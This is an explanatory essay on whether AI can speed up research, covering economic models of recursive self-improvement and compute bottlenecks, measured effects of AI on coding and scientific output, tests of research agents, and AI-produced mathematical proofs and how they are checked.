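A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes two and a half years instead of one and a half. The value of r matters more. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and there is no speed-up.

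The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, and full automation could speed up research immediately by adding a very large number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands of people. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, but the first such systems might cost much more.

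### Training runs and experiments take time

If we extend the same calculation by another two months, software becomes infinitely efficient. Nobody expects this to happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow progress before then.

The time it takes to build each new AI system may limit how much AI research can speed itself up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and software efficiency is multiplied by two in the first, four in the second and eight in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite after any number of generations. Ord expects a period of such growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

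In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training efficient enough to take less time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity*, Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative equation by Philip Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much progress extra researchers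 can add. Trammell's equation is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

### Will experiments run short of computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. According to an estimate cited in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", about 10 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

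If the stock of computers is fixed, adding AI researchers leaves each with less computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. If σ is 1 and computing accounts for two thirds of research costs, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research effort by only a third as much, in percentage terms, as doubling both inputs. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three. Their central estimates of r fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, so software alone would not sustain an acceleration.

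If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on the speed of research, but that ceiling can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If σ were 0.5 and thinking made up a third of the cost, the ceiling would be only 1.5 times the current speed.

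These calculations assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If it does, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, the original condition, r above 1, applies again even if σ is low.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion* gives two estimates of σ that lead to opposite conclusions. The high estimate leaves an explosion possible. The low one is based on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient software reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion, but developers respond by training more capable systems, so the experiments that matter remain just as scarce.

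Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, which suggests they can learn a lot from small experiments. The transformer suggests the opposite, because its advantage would have looked small in a small test. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough computing power to run this test at the largest scale.

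Data may be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. Much of AI research suits this method too, since an AI system can change a program, run it and test whether it works better.

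### Help from better chips and higher revenue

The discussion so far has assumed that only software improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. It also includes a second feedback loop, in which AI raises output and some of that output funds more research.

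A second sector can determine whether AI research speeds itself up. Suppose, for example, that r is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, and that AI does 5 per cent of chip research (with σ = 1 between its tasks).

1. If AI research effort rises by 1 per cent, software eventually becomes 0.8 per cent better.
2. Chip research effort rises by 0.05 per cent, which eventually makes chips 0.25 per cent better.
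3. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, so AI research effort rises by a further 1.05 per cent.

Since this is more than the original 1 per cent, progress accelerates, although software progress alone would have slowed. But better chips have no effect until factories have made them, so the acceleration might be slow.

The economic loop can work within a single company. An AI company with a better model earns more, buys more computers and uses them to build the next model. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" describes this as already happening, whether or not AI has had much effect on the wider economy.

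In one simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. They base the simulation on measured trends in AI progress, but they assume the extent of automation, so the simulation doesn't predict when companies will reach that level. It provides better evidence that a little automation outside software can matter than it does for the six-year timing. Ord's point about generation times matters especially here, because chips and factories take far longer to build than software.

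They also find that growth can still be explosive when some tasks are hard to automate, if machines take over tasks quickly enough. However, Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill had earlier estimated the probability that each loop would be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. Their estimates were about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip design and 80 per cent for chip production, which would require robots to build the factories. They put the probability for all three loops together at about 90 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements in what they call a rough research note, and leave out obstacles such as regulation.

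### Are the loops strong enough yet?

These estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all of the research. People still do part of it, even though AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies. A better model therefore raises total research effort by less than it would under full automation.

In "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether today's partial loop could already sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This requires the product of three quantities to be above 1.

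- The first is r.
- The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
- The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, but estimate from AI engineers' reported productivity gains that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

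The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty. Because the condition is a product, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent if r were about 60 per cent higher than Cunningham and Whitfill assumed in their note for METR. The intervals around Ho and Whitfill's estimates are wider than that. Reported productivity gains may also be too high or too low. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

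AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing data that only they have. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know three things.

- How fast is software efficiency improving inside the companies? Outside estimates have become less reliable because companies no longer reveal how much computing they use to train most leading models.
- How do companies divide their research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI systems that do research? There are no public figures at all for the last of these.
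- How much does AI contribute directly, for example as a share of technical advances?

The pace of AI progress alone can't show whether AI research can speed itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder, using a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. AI could cross this threshold before anyone noticed progress speeding up. Progress could also be rapid with the number below 1, for example because companies were adding computers and staff.

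Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose a model's running cost comes equally from two parts of its software, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that part's cost to zero would double the model's efficiency, but any further gain would have to come from the other part. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help much more with some parts of model development than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that stop when the slower parts hold back the rest.

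### Would other sciences speed up too?

Better AI software could help other sciences directly, because the same system might be able to do both AI research and chemistry. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that abundant intelligence could greatly speed up technological progress outside AI if people used it throughout the economy. Higher revenue for AI companies could also pay for computers that other researchers use.

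AI systems could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, and a program's speed is easy to check. Results in mathematics and coding are also easy to check, so these fields would probably benefit first. In biology, an AI system might have to wait weeks for an experiment to show whether its idea was right, so it would learn more slowly.

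Ho and Whitfill warn that AI companies might use their computers mainly to automate AI research instead of selling AI to others, in which case AI progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it. Other scientists would get little help in the meantime, though they might later gain access to much better systems.

Even then, they would face the limits of their own fields. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a tenfold speed-up comes with software about 360 times as efficient, but unlimited thinking would only double the output of a biology laboratory where thinking was half the cost and σ was 0.5.

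## What has AI done to research output so far?

By late 2026, there was evidence of what happened when programmers, scientists and mathematicians used general-purpose AI systems at work. Most of this evidence is about activity, such as writing code, because activity is easy to count. Fewer studies track whether that activity leads to finished work or whether experts accept the results, and there is very little evidence on whether any field is advancing faster.

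### From writing code to releasing it

Software development differs from research, but much research depends on software, and programmers leave unusually detailed records of their work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that become part of the product after an engineer submits them and colleagues check them.

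He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target after ten months.

Not all of the increase came from AI. Developers started using it at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among other developers at the company in the same month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and rose further with heavier use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent by April 2026. The company did not assign AI use at random, so this figure is uncertain too. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from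 zero, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds up over time.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure what the additional code was worth. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. By contrast, an earlier randomised trial they cite found that experienced open-source developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI.

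*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to the point where users can install it. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

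| What developers produced | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in code therefore led to only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI helps to produce at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With that σ, the earlier formula for weak links implies that output would rise by only 26 per cent if AI made half of the work (measured by cost) infinitely productive.

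This is some of the most direct evidence on σ since general-purpose AI arrived, and the estimate is lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. But it comes from software, and from a period when most teams still reviewed and released code much as they had before. If teams reorganise this work, or AI takes over more of it, the same increase in code could lead to more releases.

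More releases did not lead to more use either. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has generally increased since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use, which would include most research code.

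### More papers from each scientist

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations, according to *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences relied on AI.

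These differences are probably much larger than the effect of AI itself. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely to adopt new methods, and they would have published more anyway. The study also covers several decades, so much of the AI in it is specialised machine learning rather than chatbots or agents.

Hao and colleagues also found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other research, possibly because scientists use AI where data are already plentiful. If so, more scientists would be working on the same questions, which would mean a lower λ. The evidence is mixed, since AlphaFold seems to have drawn biologists towards proteins they had neglected.

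In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts of about 2 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) for signs of chatbot-written text. Authors' output rose after their first abstract with these signs, by about a third on a site used mainly by physicists and computer scientists and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. Authors who were not native English speakers tended to gain the most, which suggests that AI saved them time on writing. However, some scientists may have turned to a chatbot because they had several papers ready to write up, in which case the chatbot did not cause the increase.

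Their results also suggest that writing style has become a poor guide to quality. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to later appear in a journal, but the relationship was reversed among papers with signs of AI use. Editors and readers who used to judge a manuscript partly by its writing now have to examine the research more closely, and do so for more manuscripts.

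In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data in a widely reported study of AI in a materials laboratory, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student, had reported in 2024 that a large company gave an AI tool to randomly chosen teams among its 1,018 scientists, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Leading economists praised the paper, which seemed to provide much stronger evidence than other studies because it reported a randomised comparison with real discoveries as the outcome. Nobody outside the supposed experiment could check the data. The figures still appear in older articles about AI and science, but they are not evidence of AI's effect on research.

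### Giving agents a whole research question

Studies of coding tools and chatbots measure how AI helps people do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an AI agent could do a research project by itself. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Nobody had published the answers, so the agents could not look them up.

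The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to the internet and to powerful computers for experiments. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven experts who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to those of the original researchers.

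The agents failed at deciding what to do with their results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, with only a quick test of the first of three approaches. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a "huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments.

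Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. The test predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models.

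Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the best-known case, one of three papers submitted to a conference workshop by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough for acceptance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. A developer could therefore submit many papers, have some accepted by chance, and report only those.

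Agents do better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests in which agents have outperformed human experts, for example at making a small language model train faster. An agent in such a test can try thousands of changes and keep those that raise the score. It doesn't have to decide which question is worth answering or whether the evidence is good enough, which is where the agents in the two research projects failed.

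### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a problem can be both important and easy to score. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses Lean in this way. Its 68 problems were posed or studied by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left behind hundreds of open questions, and nobody had solved any of them by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose problems he considered both difficult and important.

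Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. When Epoch gave Astra more money and several attempts per problem, the total rose to five. Each successful attempt cost less than $1,400, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A laboratory that wanted one of these problems solved would have to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

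The test may understate what AI can do, because the model had to find a proof and also write it in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, in an 18-page argument. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly to prove a known theorem that was missing from Lean's library.

The results improved quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. That count includes any solutions found by people, but many came from a single release by OpenAI. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before August.

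In that release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that was not available to the public. They covered 372 groups of results and came from tests on about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. They very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much, each published group would have cost between $1,100 and $11,000, since the model was tested on nearly 11 problems for every group published.

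The 372 published groups amount to about 9 per cent of the problems, but the true success rate could be higher or lower. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI published the manuscripts it judged significant enough. It may have left out correct solutions to minor problems, and some of the published ones may turn out to be wrong. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had claimed a 45 per cent success rate in an earlier announcement. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so others cannot easily repeat the rest.

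### What checking has found

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after publishing them, because one proof contained a sign error, and corrected 14 others. Specialists could not have read all 722 in a few days, so finding problems in only 17 does not show that the rest are sound.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. These results are much less likely to contain mistakes, but somebody still has to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had done this for the whole collection.

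Some results are easier to check than others. One of the most important concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where this function equals zero, and OpenAI's model ruled out a large part of the region where those zeros might be. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error, and another person has repeated the computer check. A solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether equations have solutions in fractions, is much harder to check. It is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release, so it would fail if either were wrong.

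A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, apparently by a different argument. So mathematicians who studied the paper to learn why the result was true were not reading the argument the computer had checked.

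In late October OpenAI claimed that the model had also proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Such a proof would solve the first half of another famous problem. Five physicists brought together by OpenAI took about two weeks to confirm that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

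The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. He considered the method promising but very complicated, and thought too few people were able to carry it through. The supply of human thinking limited progress here, and the AI seems to have provided what was missing. Witten expects the second half of the problem to take much longer because it has no similar starting point.

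On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had chosen the approach, and Claude supplied several of the main steps, which Alpöge said he did not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) quotes James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, as being 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof is correct, but reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. A few days later 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, said that researchers had verified the proof, but it gave no details. The proof is probably right, but independent confirmation appears to have been incomplete at the end of November.

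### How much is an unexplained proof worth?

A correct proof that nobody understands may at first add little to what people can produce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to become useful once mathematicians understand the new ideas in them, and argues that mathematics has always contributed to science and technology this way.

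Mathematicians can sometimes use a result before they understand its proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties. But he did not know whether anybody understood the proof, and nobody had finished checking it. If the proof is wrong, anything he builds on it could be wrong too.

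Other results have already led to further work. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper to the zeta function result within days. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model's disproof of the Erdős conjecture about distances, announced in May 2026, had inspired new developments in both fields by August. Follow-up work is a better sign of research output than the number of manuscripts because it shows that other people could use something in the proof. It will take years to know how many of the 372 results are useful in this way.

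### What AI companies say about their own research

AI companies probably use AI in research more than anyone else. Chan and colleagues collected what three of them have reported.

| Company | What it reports | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026 | How much code AI writes |
| Anthropic | The share of research and development that AI completed autonomously rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August | Work that people supervised only at a high level |
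| OpenAI | Staff use AI in "practically all parts of the company" | How widely people use AI |
| Google | Staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas | How widely people use AI |

These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders cannot check them. The companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and several of Chan's co-authors work for Anthropic or OpenAI. Kirgis and colleagues describe one claim that is hard to assess for this reason. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document it published about the system does not mention this.

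Even if the figures are accurate, they do not measure how much faster research has become. Code is only part of AI research, and Demirer and colleagues found that much more code can lead to only a few more releases. Anthropic's 26 per cent is a closer measure of the speed-up. Suppose the work AI now completes used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time, and they spend the time saved on the remaining work. They would then get about 35 per cent more done, since 1/(1 − 0.26) is about 1.35. To double the pace of research, AI would have to complete work that used to take half of their time.

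The true gain could be smaller, because supervising AI takes time and AI may do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Running a thousand extra tests, for example, would raise AI's share of the work without saving researchers any time. The gain could also be larger if those extra tests led to better decisions. We can't tell which effect was stronger without knowing what the extra work contributed.

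The pace of AI progress is closer to a measure of output. Chan and colleagues describe it as rapid but largely steady over the last few years, which is consistent with a modest gain from automation but doesn't prove one. Companies also spent much more on computing power and staff over this period. AI could still have contributed substantially if ideas were getting harder to find, but steady progress makes it unlikely that AI had already multiplied AI research output several times.

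### Where work now waits

In each of these cases, AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to produce a candidate, such as a piece of code, a manuscript or a proof. The candidates then have to wait for someone to check them, choose between them or understand them.

This happened quickly at the software company that set the target for its engineers. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes.

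Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, so some of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. However, this measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain, and the effects of a team no longer understanding its own software would take longer than a few months to appear.

Organisations that develop AI show signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show traces of AI. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for most of it. The pattern could be quite different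 in the organisations' private code, where most of their research takes place.

Checking can limit research output. Suppose the specialists in a field can check 100 results a month, and researchers used to submit 90. If AI raises submissions to 300, the number of checked results rises by only 11 per cent, from 90 to 100. The field could gain more than that if the specialists checked the 100 most valuable results, but identifying those also takes time.

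Easier checking would therefore help this field more than another increase in submissions. Lean already makes checking easier in part of mathematics, where five physicists could confirm in two weeks that a million lines of code proved the right statement. Most sciences have no comparable tool, because checking a result requires an experiment.

AI may be able to do more of the judging in other fields too. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but both papers were too weak to test whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But the agents in the two research projects could not make use of the sound criticism they received. More computing power would not have helped, because both stopped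 before spending half of their budget for running the model.

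## Is the change one of amount or of kind?

People who say AI is transforming research may mean any of three things. The most modest claim is that AI provides more of the labour that research has always used. A stronger claim is that AI changes the law of growth, because a company can build and copy an AI researcher, while a human researcher has to be born, grow up and study. The boldest claim is that AI will do research that no number of people could do.

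These claims don't have to be true together. A one-off gain in scientists' productivity would add labour without changing the law of growth. A fast-growing population of AI systems, each no better than an average scientist, would change that law even if they found nothing beyond human reach.

| Claim | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| More labour | A field advances about as much as it would have if it had hired more people |
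| A new law of growth | Research effort keeps growing much faster than the number of researchers, at a pace that depends on investment in AI |
| New reach | AI solves problems that very large groups of experts could not solve in any reasonable time |

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest a demanding standard for new reach in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They define an artificial superintelligence as one that would reliably do better than that group on almost any problem.

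Nobody can run this comparison, so the evidence has to be indirect. The Yang–Mills proof looks like the result of more labour, since Witten thought that more mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it decades ago. Many more people had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, over a much longer time, so its proof would be better evidence of a change of kind, although a mathematician chose the approach.

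### The case for continuity

Charles Jones argues that AI may simply continue the long process of automation during which American income per person has kept growing by about 2 per cent a year. If some tasks still need people, they could hold growth back. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, growth is only 2.5 per cent a year in 2075.

This record is a good reason not to assume that an impressive technology will change the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do a researcher's whole job, because people using earlier machines still had to choose the questions and judge the answers. Steady growth also doesn't rule out a sudden change, because AI research effort barely affects the total until it approaches the amount of human effort.

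### When money can buy more researchers

Spending more cannot permanently raise the growth rate of human research effort. Suppose a country with a constant population always spends 3 per cent of its income on research. If income and wages both grow by 2 per cent a year, the research budget and each researcher's salary also grow by 2 per cent, so the country can pay for the same number of researchers every year. It could recruit more by spending a larger share of its income, but only until it ran out of suitable people.

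The cost of an AI researcher doesn't have to rise with wages. If it stayed constant, the same budget would buy 2 per cent more AI research labour each year. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a given AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Sustaining Moore's law required an 18-fold rise in research effort. An organisation could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. However, reassigning computers is a one-off gain, and fields cannot all do it at once. Lasting growth requires more computers or cheaper AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together give about tenfold growth a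 year, which would produce an 18-fold increase in 15 months.

AI cognitive labour would change the source of growth in R, the research effort, but not the idea production function itself. In Kremer's account of early history, better technology supported a larger population, which in turn produced more ideas. AI could restore this feedback, with investment in computers taking the place of births. Growth would speed up only if this feedback outweighed the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

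### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that human brain power may be the main limit on civilisation's development. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) lists several ways machines could exceed human brain power. He developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same title, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. The table combines some of the differences that the guide and Genewein and colleagues describe.

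| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons are slow, and nobody can speed them up much | Electronic components can be about ten million times faster than neurons |
| Copying | Each new researcher needs years of education | A copy starts with everything the original has learned |
| Shared learning | Researchers have to explain what they know | Copies of a model can pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings |
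| Breadth | Most researchers know one field well | Current models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet |

Some of these advantages are smaller in practice than they look. A model needs an enormous number of operations to produce each word, so the speed of its chip doesn't make it think ten million times faster than a person. Developers usually freeze a model's internal settings before releasing it, so most of the shared learning happens during training.

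In his book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

One fast worker can often replace several slower ones, but the reverse is not always true. In the guide's example of looking up a fact online, a person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner. Groups do best on tasks that can be divided into parts and need little communication. A group may also benefit from its members' different knowledge, but a single fast worker could try different approaches in turn.

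Faster or more numerous minds mainly add labour, though enough of either could solve some problems that were previously out of reach. Only better minds could solve such problems from the start. Bostrom suggests in his essay that better designs and learning algorithms may matter even more than processing power but are harder to predict. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others.

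### Would breadth remove the burden of knowledge?

When the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred images, astronomers sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, use this example to show how a method from one field can help another. For that to happen, somebody has to know about both the method and the problem. An AI system that had absorbed the literature of both fields could make the connection without two specialists meeting, and its copies would not need years of training.

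This would remove much of the burden of knowledge for AI, but perhaps not most of the difficulty of finding ideas. By the earlier rough estimate, larger teams explain about a quarter of the decline in research productivity. If AI removed that quarter, β for the US economy would fall from about 3 to 2.25, and ideas would grow a third faster in the long run for the same growth in research effort. The gain could be larger, because that estimate may be too low. But people checking the AI's work would still face the burden.

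Knowing everything that people have written may not be enough to form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this possible limit the "abstraction barrier". Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model would work out general relativity if it were trained on as much text as models are now, but with only science from before Newton. They also cite N. Lawrence's argument that people form compact, general concepts because they communicate so slowly, a pressure that machines don't face.

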